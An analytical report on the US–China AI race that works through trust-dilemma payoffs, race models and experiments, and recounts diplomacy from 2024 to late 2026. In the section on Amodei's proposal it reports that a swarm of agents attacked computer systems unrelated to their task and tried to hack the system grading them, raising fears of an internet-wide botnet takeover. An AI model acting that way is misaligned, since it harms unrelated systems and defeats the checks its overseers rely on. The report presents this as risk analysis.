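In the trust dilemma, a country whose rival holds back scores 10 if it also holds back but only 2 if it races, because the winner of a race might still lose control of its AI, provoke a war or destroy its own democracy. But a country that expects its rival to race has no reason to hold back, so what each does depends on how far it trusts the other.

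### How much trust is enough?

The critical trust level is the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which one's own restraint is worthwhile. Katzke and Futerman describe it in words, but it is easy to calculate from the payoffs. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. On average, a country can expect:

- from restraint: pR + (1 − p)S
- from racing: pT + (1 − p)P

Restraint is at least as good as racing when

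p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S)

The left side is what a country gains by holding back if its rival does too, multiplied by the chance that it does. The right side is what the country loses by holding back if the rival races, multiplied by the chance of that. Solving for p gives

critical trust level = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above (1 − 0) / ((10 − 2) + (1 − 0)), or 1/9 (about 11%). If the chance is 50%, restraint is worth 5 on average and racing 1.5. This is why they think an agreement could work even if inspectors sometimes missed a violation.

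The low figure depends heavily on the assumptions that losing the race is only one point worse than both countries racing and that a lone racer's victory is almost worthless. The paper also says that the critical level falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, which is true only if the other payoffs stay the same. If mutual restraint were worth 100 and racing alone 99, with losing still one point below mutual racing, the gap would be enormous, but the critical level would be 1/(1 + 1), or 50%.

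### What the fear of repression changes

Someone who fears that China would use superintelligence to impose its kind of rule on the world will not give losing to China a value of 0. Jervis thought the worst result of being exploited was loss of sovereignty, which people fear more when the other side's values are very different from their own. He therefore expected extreme differences in ideology to make conflict worse.

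These variations on Katzke and Futerman's game are illustrations, and nobody has measured the payoffs.

| Illustration | R | T | P | S | Critical trust level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman's numbers | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |
| Losing means rule by a repressive rival | 10 | 2 | 1 | −20 | 72% |
| The same, but a country that races still has an even chance of losing | 10 | 2 | −9.5 | −20 | 57% |
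| A deal would keep this country behind | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Racing alone pays more than mutual restraint | 10 | 12 | 1 | 0 | No level is enough |

If losing is worth −20, the critical level of trust is 21/29, or about 72%. The country still prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome. But at 50% trust, restraint is now worth −5 on average and racing is still worth 1.5, so the country races.

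That calculation assumes that a country that races is safe from the outcome it fears, but it might race and lose. If both countries raced and it had an even chance of losing, the race would be worth −9.5 to it, halfway between 1 and −20, and the critical level would fall to 57%. The case for America racing out of fear of Chinese rule therefore depends on how much racing lowers the chance of it.

The fourth variation fits China's complaint that a slowdown would freeze the American lead. If Beijing expects a payoff of only 4 from mutual restraint, it needs to be three times as confident of American restraint as in the original game. The Communist Party may also believe that an American superintelligence would end its rule. That belief would raise China's critical level, just as fear of Chinese rule raises America's.

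One frightened country is enough to start a race. Suppose the United States will hold back only if it sees at least a 72% chance that China will too, but it puts that chance at 60%. China has the original payoffs and needs only an 11% chance of American restraint. The United States races. China expects this and puts the chance of American restraint close to zero, so it races too, even though both countries would have preferred mutual restraint.

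More trust doesn't help if the payoff from racing alone is above 10. At exactly 10, a country would hold back only if it were certain that its rival would too. Above 10, it would be in a prisoner's dilemma and would race even with that certainty. An agreement would then have to change the payoffs, for example through a penalty large enough to make cheating worse than complying.

Jervis notes that players can also cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they expect to play it repeatedly, since each can punish the other later. That works for ordinary competition in chips or software, but much less well for superintelligence if the winner gets a permanent advantage and no longer has to fear punishment.

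### Ten per cent against twenty

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational government builds superintelligence despite the danger. The United States is about to build it, and believes there is a 10% chance that it will lose control and endanger human survival. It also believes that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead. China would then either lose control or gain a decisive advantage, and the American government considers these equally bad. It goes ahead because it prefers a 10% chance of disaster to a 20% chance.

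This example requires far more trust than their table of payoffs does. If disaster counts as 0 and its absence as 1, building is worth 0.9 whatever China would have done, so T and P are both 0.9, while R is 1 and S is 0. The critical trust level is 0.9 / (0.1 + 0.9), or 90%. The United States should stop only if it thinks China is at least 90% likely to hold back, but in the example it puts that chance at 80%.

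The critical level is 11% in one part of the paper and 90% in another because the two parts are based on different assumptions about racing. In the table, a race is nearly as bad as defeat. In the example, America has a 90% chance of building superintelligence, and success completely removes the threat from China.

The example leaves out the other dangers that the paper's main argument relies on. If war and a seizure of power at home together added more than ten percentage points to the risk of building, stopping would be better. If an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20% to 5%, the United States would do better to stop even if building carried only a 10% risk.

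The answer also depends on whether Chinese domination would be as bad as human extinction. Suppose it would be a quarter as bad, and China would run the same 10% risk of losing control. Stopping then carries a 20% chance of an outcome that is on average about a third as bad as extinction, equivalent to a 6.5% chance of extinction. That is less than the 10% risk from building, so the United States should stop. If Chinese domination would be half as bad as extinction, building is still slightly better.

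### Do leaders see it this way?

Katzke and Futerman describe what a rational leader who accepts their assumptions should want. Actual leaders may believe in the prize but not the danger. When Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins", he implies that winning alone would be very good, which would make the race a prisoner's dilemma. Defense Secretary Hegseth, who considers moving too slowly riskier than imperfect alignment, seems to think that falling behind would be much worse than racing. Rendall and colleagues find that the administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people intended.

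They also quote a warning from the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. During the Cold War, some Americans said "Better dead than Red", meaning they would rather risk nuclear war than lose to communism. The three fear that officials will reason the same way about AI and accept a risk of more than 10% that people lose control of it, because falling behind China seems worse.

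The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view during the Second World War, when scientists wondered whether the first atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. He thought it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. A leader who felt that way about superintelligence would hold back even if the rival were certain to race, so trust wouldn't matter. A president or general secretary seems unlikely to say this in public.

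Some leaders may not believe in superintelligence at all, in which case they should expect neither a decisive victory nor a fatal defeat. The H200 sales fit that view. Such a view makes war less likely, but it also gives a government little reason to accept strict limits, since the race no longer looks dangerous and being ahead is still an advantage.

Less is known about how China's leaders see the payoffs. Some of their scientific advisers fear losing control of AI, but the state security chief did not include that risk among his six main ones. So there is no good evidence that either government sees the payoffs as Katzke and Futerman do.

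### Five things that make restraint easier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that help AI companies cooperate on safety. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time. The paper is about companies competing for customers, not about rivalry between states, but the factors match the parts of the trust calculation.

| Factor | Effect on the calculation | The United States and China in late 2026 |
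|---|---|---|
| High trust | Raises p | Trust is low on both sides |
| Shared upside | Raises R | Both would gain from fewer accidents, but China fears a deal would keep it behind |
| Low exposure | Raises S | America has a lead to fall back on, while China has much less compute |
| Low advantage | Lowers T | Depends on whether superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage |
| Shared downside | Lowers P | Experts in both countries see the danger, but their leaders may not |

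Lowering the advantage of racing alone would help most in a prisoner's dilemma, because no amount of trust is enough while racing alone brings the best outcome. Like Arbel and Tokson, Askell and colleagues warn that being first may bring less than people expect, since later companies can build on the first company's research. Leaders who understood this would have less reason to race, even if they didn't trust each other any more than before.

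Fear of repression affects the race mainly through exposure, which may also be the easiest factor to change. A country that could survive falling behind has less to fear from restraint. It can reduce its exposure by protecting its power grid against hackers, keeping its nuclear forces hard to find, and making sure that its allies also have strong AI.

Making the rival less vulnerable can help too. Around 1960, some American defence analysts argued that the United States would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because Soviet leaders who didn't fear a surprise attack would be less tempted to fire first. By the same reasoning, Washington might gain from convincing Beijing that American AI will never be able to find and destroy China's nuclear weapons. But many Americans who want a decisive advantage over China want that ability.

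## When do models and experiments show rivals holding back?

In the trust dilemma, a country either races or holds back. Real developers can also cut safety work by degrees, and they vary in how much they know about their rivals' progress. Researchers have built mathematical models of AI races that include these complications, and some have paid people to play a race as a game. In the models, rivals hold back mainly when they think a catastrophe would be much worse than losing, when cutting corners has little effect on who wins, and when each can soon see whether the other has slowed down.

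### How knowing more can make a race more dangerous

Much of the later work builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, everyone suffers a disaster.

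A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

The table gives the probability of disaster when no team can do better by changing its own safety level. The figures follow from the paper's formulas with μ = 2.

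| | Teams know no one's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety if it is weak. But a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too, which limits the danger. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the danger comes from close races. The leader knows that a team just behind could overtake it by dropping precautions, so it reduces its own first. With e = 1 and a capability gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

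The risk can be higher when teams know only their own capabilities than when all capabilities are public. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, it is 56% rather than 42%. If no team knows even its own capability, the risk is never higher than in either of these cases, but a government can hardly choose not to know how good its own AI is.

### When luck matters

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also affects who wins. Its "decisiveness" parameter, m, sets how much a small lead matters. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 52% of the time at m = 1, 73% at m = 10 and 99% at m = 50.

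They find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, above about m = 6 in their main simulation. A state that learns more about its rival may find that they are far apart, which gives both less reason to gamble, or that they are close, which tempts both to cut corners. That temptation fades quickly as luck becomes more important, because cutting corners then gives a state little advantage. A state that doesn't know its rival's capabilities and suspects it is behind keeps gambling for longer. Armstrong and colleagues got a more pessimistic result because they had, in effect, set decisiveness to infinity.

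Emery-Xu and colleagues apply this to the American missile build-up that began in the late 1950s. Khrushchev had boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the United States couldn't check. If Moscow had credibly revealed how few missiles it had, the Americans might have built fewer. By contrast, when the Soviets publicly launched the first satellite in 1957, Washington saw a close race and sped up. The historical cases illustrate the theory but don't test it. One of them, South Africa's secret nuclear programme, is supposed to show a narrow gap with a capable leader, though South Africa's capability was never close to either superpower's.

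Decisiveness can also change during a race. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long the work would take, and they pressed ahead despite worries about safety. The AI race could change in the same way if developers learn to predict what it takes to build superintelligence.

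According to the article, if autocracies mind a disaster less than democracies do, a democracy racing against one will also cut back on safety. The article bases the assumption about autocracies on evidence that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. Nobody has shown that Beijing cares less than Washington about losing control of AI.

### When a pause serves each side's own interest

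Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would suit two self-interested countries. Their model has four main quantities:

- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability.
- σ is the uncertainty about who wins.
- W is the size of the winner's prize. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W.
- C is the cost of losing control of the AI, which gives both countries −C.

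Each country either pauses, with a safety level of 1, or races, with a safety level of 0.85. A racing country that wins therefore has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A country that races gains 0.15 in capability over one that pauses. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

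Take two level countries with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, values the paper uses in its first example. Each has a 50% chance if both do the same, but one that races against a paused rival wins 82% of the time. Suppose C = 3, so that catastrophe is three times as far below defeat as victory is above it. If the rival pauses:

- pausing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.50
- racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 3) = 0.33

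Each country should therefore pause if it expects the other to. If it expects the other to race, pausing is worth −0.19 and racing −0.03, so it should race. This is a trust dilemma with a critical trust level of about 48%. The result changes with C:

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Race |
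| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 | Do what the rival does |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Pause |

The appendix to the paper gives the exact turning points. If q is a country's chance of losing when both make the same choice, it should pause alongside a paused rival when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

and should pause even against a racing rival when

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1

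| Situation | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level countries, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Same, but more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Same, but a smaller prize (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader with Δ = 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Any | 1.4 |
| Its follower | 3.6 | 16.4 |

The last two rows count against the idea that China will agree to limits once the United States is far enough ahead. With Δ = 0.2, the leader wins 88% of the time if both make the same choice. At C = 3, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, but the follower races because racing is its only good chance of winning. If the two agreed to share enough of the benefits to lower W to 0.7, the follower's turning point would fall from 3.6 to 2.2, and both would pause.

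In this model, even when both countries pause, one of them goes on to build superintelligence safely and gets the prize. Pausing is therefore closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a moratorium, during which neither country would get the prize. The authors describe σ partly as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations somebody always wins.

Nobody knows how high either government puts C. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes set up from 2023. Most of this evidence is Western, and little of it concerns the current leaders in Washington and Beijing. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence. A leader who thinks defeat is as bad as catastrophe has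 a C of zero and, in a level race with these values, would never pause.

### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

Each side in these models chooses only once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

AI development can run at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, somewhere in between. There is no danger as long as the best AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster that would end both firms' profits could come at any time. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. What the firms do depends on the risk they would run by racing:

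- Below (1 − g)(α − β), they can't sustain pacing.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still stable but all-out racing isn't.

In one of the paper's examples, g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. Between those values, both firms would earn more if both paced, but each will race if it expects the other to race. Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms gain less by outrunning it. At g = 0.9, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

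Pacing gets harder if firms can hide their progress. Suppose two firms have agreed to develop at half speed and one secretly goes at full speed for four months. By the time its rival finds out, the cheater has a lead worth two months of full-speed work, and the rival can't close the gap by racing too. At moderate levels of risk, pacing survives only if the delay before cheating is discovered is short enough. American labs create such a delay when they keep their strongest models in-house for months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in the labs could shorten it.

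Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), is about firms that cannot resume racing once they stop. Here trust means a firm's belief that its rival is rational, rather than a fanatic who will never stop. With too little trust, both firms race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or never. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

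At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can discourage firms from stopping. A firm that will learn within days that its rival has stopped may prefer to keep going until it finds out. When both firms reason this way, neither wants to stop first. Stopping immediately becomes the better choice again only if detection is even faster.

Armstrong and colleagues seem to recommend secrecy, and Fudenberg and Koh mostly recommend openness, but they are writing about different information. A country may be tempted to cut corners when it learns that a rival is nearly as capable, while it has one less reason to do so when it learns that the rival is keeping to an agreed pace. Washington can learn how good a Chinese model is from a published test score, but not whether its maker is holding back.

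### How people played the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round both players chose Safe, which moved them 1.0 step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more immediately, 2.4 units instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine. The player who had gone further won 100 units, or the two split the prize if they tied.

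Choosing Unsafe was risky only for a player who won or tied. The researchers set the maximum risk of losing everything at 10%, 60% or 90% and multiplied it by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. Under the 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in two-thirds of the rounds faced a 40% risk.

Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would average about 61 each when the maximum was 10%, 27 when it was 60% and 7 when it was 90%. So at the two higher levels, both players had a lot to gain from holding back together.

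Many players didn't hold back, even at 90%. The comparison the researchers had planned in advance found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% levels. A player's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, also didn't predict how often that player chose Unsafe.

The rival's last move mattered more. When a player had chosen Safe and the two were level, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were 80–90% higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. It was barely statistically significant in one version of the full analysis and not significant in another. The researchers found both patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment should check them.

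The experiment also can't show that competition made people reckless, because no one played without a rival. If the winner's gamble failed, the loser kept their own earnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt both sides. People might play differently if their choices could ruin someone else.

### How language models played

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models. People used all eleven patterns that the researchers identified, while most of the models kept to a few.

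These percentages change with the instructions a model is given, so they don't reveal a fixed attitude to safety. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 6% of the time when it was leading and its instructions described a cautious executive, and 63% when they described a bold one. When the researchers tested how well one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Stronger models would surely do better at this, and none of the models in the study is among the strongest of late 2026.

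Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, gave 15 somewhat older models 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, such as a defence minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. The models failed to choose the action that was best for everyone 39% of the time. In prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus chose that action in 98% of cases, DeepSeek V3.2 in 8% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. Racing is the self-interested choice in a prisoner's dilemma, so the low scores aren't errors of reasoning. The results for trust dilemmas are more worrying, because the models chose restraint only 57% of the time even though mutual restraint is the best outcome for each side. An official who asked different companies' chatbots whether to trust a rival could get opposite advice.

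### How well the assumptions fit the United States and China

The race models treat each side as a single decision-maker, but a government that wanted to pause would have to restrain several companies that are racing one another. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, going from two teams to five raised the risk from zero to 60% when nobody knew anyone's capability. Companies may also race when their country would be better off if they didn't. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that once the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. So even if a moratorium serves a country's own interest, its government would still have to make its companies comply.

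Roussel and colleagues also assume that both countries consider a catastrophe equally bad. Suppose instead that Beijing's C is 3 and Washington's is 1, with the two countries level. Washington races whatever Beijing does. Beijing would join a pause but won't pause alone, so it races too. For a shared pause, both governments must be worried about a catastrophe, and each must know that the other is.

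Most of these models have a single finish line. If AI is several contests, as Kahl argues, losing one of them matters less, which lowers W and makes restraint easier. But the loser might still build its own dangerous system later. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous when the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's, because each side bears less of the harm from its own carelessness. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model has no finish line, and its hopeful results depend on that. A firm in the model keeps to the agreed pace partly for fear of how its rival would respond later.

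In all of these models, each country's progress is independent of the other's, so the follower keeps going at its own speed when the leader slows down. If Chinese labs rely heavily on distilling American AI, the United States would lose less of its lead by pausing alone than these models suggest, and it would need less trust in China to try it.

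## What has distrust done to attempts at restraint since 2024?

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI in Geneva, Lima, Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen since May 2024. They have agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and that their governments should have a way to contact each other about AI incidents. They have published nothing that limits how powerful either country's AI may become. Distrust is one reason, but President Trump would probably have refused such a limit even if he had trusted China.

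| Meeting | What the governments put in writing | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Separate accounts, with no joint statement | Any commitment |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Other weapons, and any means of checking |
| Beijing, May 2026 | China announced government talks on AI, while the American fact sheet didn't mention AI | What the talks would cover |
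| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A Chinese summary calling for AI safety and human control | The understanding on military decisions that an American official described the next day |

### Two meetings under Biden

The Geneva meeting was the first formal meeting on AI between the two governments, and each delegation used part of it to repeat its main complaint. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their technology. Neither side announced a date for another round.

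In Lima six months later, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should make decisions about nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in their summaries. They agreed even though their talks on nuclear arms had stalled, as Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported. It probably helped that neither leader wanted to hand that decision to a computer anyway. The agreement still allows AI to do almost everything that comes before the decision, such as assessing whether a radar signal is a missile and recommending a response to a president who has a few minutes to choose.

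Two years passed between the Geneva meeting and the next agreement to hold government talks on AI. Distrust doesn't fully explain the gap. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety on the first day of his second term, and he and Xi spent much of 2025 fighting a trade war, which they suspended that October.

### The talks resume

Relations were poor when Trump flew to Beijing in May 2026. The White House had accused Chinese entities of stealing frontier AI on an "industrial scale". Two days before Trump landed, prosecutors unsealed charges accusing a California mayor of acting as an illegal agent of China, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Beijing had blocked Meta from buying a Chinese-founded company that makes AI agents.

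The two leaders agreed to talk about AI anyway. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Anthropic had recently held back its Mythos model because hackers could have misused it. Criminals with a model like that would threaten both governments, so each has a reason to stop them even if it doesn't trust the other.

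The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Trump's visit to China lists 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm goods, but doesn't mention the AI talks. China's foreign ministry confirmed the talks four days after Trump left, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested discussing chip exports separately from AI to create a better atmosphere. The governments instead added AI to their existing trade talks and held the first AI session in September, during the eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired it. Both are senior enough to get things done, and they meet often. But they also have to argue about tariffs, rare earths and chips, so a breakdown in the trade talks could easily end the AI talks too.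 The trade truce expires on January 10, 2027.

### The Washington summit

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25, and the two governments published nearly matching texts. They set up a dialogue to "exchange views" on AI's risks and benefits, and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. The texts differed mainly in what they called the technology. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording" and continued to write "AI", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

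The vagueness about incidents is more serious. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody knew which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would sit at each end of the channel.

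These details matter more when the two sides distrust each other. A government that reports an accident also reveals a weakness, so it has a reason to wait until it is sure the rival will find out anyway. The rival may suspect that the reported accident was a failed attack. Either side can also refuse to use a line of communication. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

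A working channel would make a crisis less dangerous, but it wouldn't slow either country's AI. As the summit's results came out, Trump told reporters that the "United States of America is not going to be putting on brakes," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He suspected the Chinese of wanting "to stop our progress" because America was ahead, and he didn't want to share technology, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

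Trump put the American lead at one to two years, well above the six or seven months that most measurements suggest. In the same Straits Times article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought this confidence made Trump more willing to allow talks. Bessent likewise claimed that Beijing and Washington can talk because the US is ahead. But Trump also gave the lead as his reason for holding back from closer cooperation, so it seems to have made real concessions harder even as it made talks easier.

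### The unwritten understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The summary contains nothing about AI in war.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans in control of military AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Bessent may well have described the conversation correctly, since Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" the same day and Xi's published remarks are compatible with Bessent's account. But the Chinese summary doesn't confirm it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge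 of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

It isn't even clear what they agreed. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes three versions from the one interview:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

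If a general approved an attack and a swarm of drones then chose and hit its own targets, the attack would violate the first version but satisfy the third.

The first version would also require a change in American practice. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't require a person to approve each decision. In February the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its ban on using Claude in weapons that kill without human control. On September 30 Defense Secretary Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies, and having a person approve every step would slow it down.

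The Lima statement covers less than the Shenzhen understanding, but both governments published it, so either could embarrass the other by quoting it. Beijing could abandon the Shenzhen understanding without contradicting anything it has said in public.

### What the dialogue has produced

Bessent described the agenda on November 10. According to The Straits Times, he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement "in command". Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that he also mentioned AI agents that nobody can control, and hacking or biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors.

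Taiwan's United Daily News (2026) reported that the next session would be on November 27. By early December, neither government seems to have published any result from it or announced that the incident channel is working. Governments often keep technical talks quiet, so this silence is weak evidence that the talks failed.

Three days before that date, the Chinese news site Caixin published a proposal by Abiri, who had earlier criticised the idea that countries must sacrifice safety rules to win the AI race. He wanted the talks to cover what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's agenda is close to this, but an exchange of "best practices" leaves each government free to ignore what it hears. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on December 14 and 15, according to Sky News Arabia (2026).

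### An American proposal to slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026, eleven days before Xi arrived in Washington. The reactions to it show how distrust can lead one side to see the other's caution as a threat.

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

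He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier AI company gives outside evaluators the sort of continuing access that an employee has, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without the government's help.
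3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as possible, and take seriously the problem of checking that everyone complies.

Anthropic would keep training models under this plan, but more slowly. Amodei hoped companies could use an extra year or two to make AI much safer.

He also attached conditions for China. He wrote that Washington should "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" and should crack down on smuggling and on renting chips abroad. The Chinese commerce ministry replied that this was "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

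The Global Times asked three Chinese researchers for their views. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, complained that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down and increase the American lead. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar who favours limited cooperation with Washington, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, thought that a company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business once people believe its technology will decide a nation's security.

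Amodei and his Chinese critics were both describing the plan accurately. He thinks American companies can safely slow down only if Chinese ones can't overtake them, so his caution depends on chip limits. He promised that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". An American senator would find that reassuring, but a Chinese official would take it to mean that China would still be behind when the slowdown ended.

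Chip limits protect the United States if it holds back and China races, so they lower its critical trust level, the amount of trust it needs before it will hold back. But they also raise China's level, because they reduce what China can expect to gain if both hold back. If they raise China's level by more than they lower America's, they make a joint slowdown less likely.

But Beijing didn't stop the plan, whose first two steps don't require China's consent. The second step needed help from the American government, which didn't want to give it. Trump dismissed the idea of a slowdown the day after the essay appeared. China's commerce ministry nevertheless treated the proposal as the policy of "the US", as Stan points out, although Amodei was writing as the head of a private company that was fighting the administration in court. No American official had offered Beijing a slowdown.

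Some American companies slowed down without waiting for either government. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman scaled back development in September and wrote that no amount of "American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Altman was talking about pressure from other American companies, which is easier to relieve than pressure from China.

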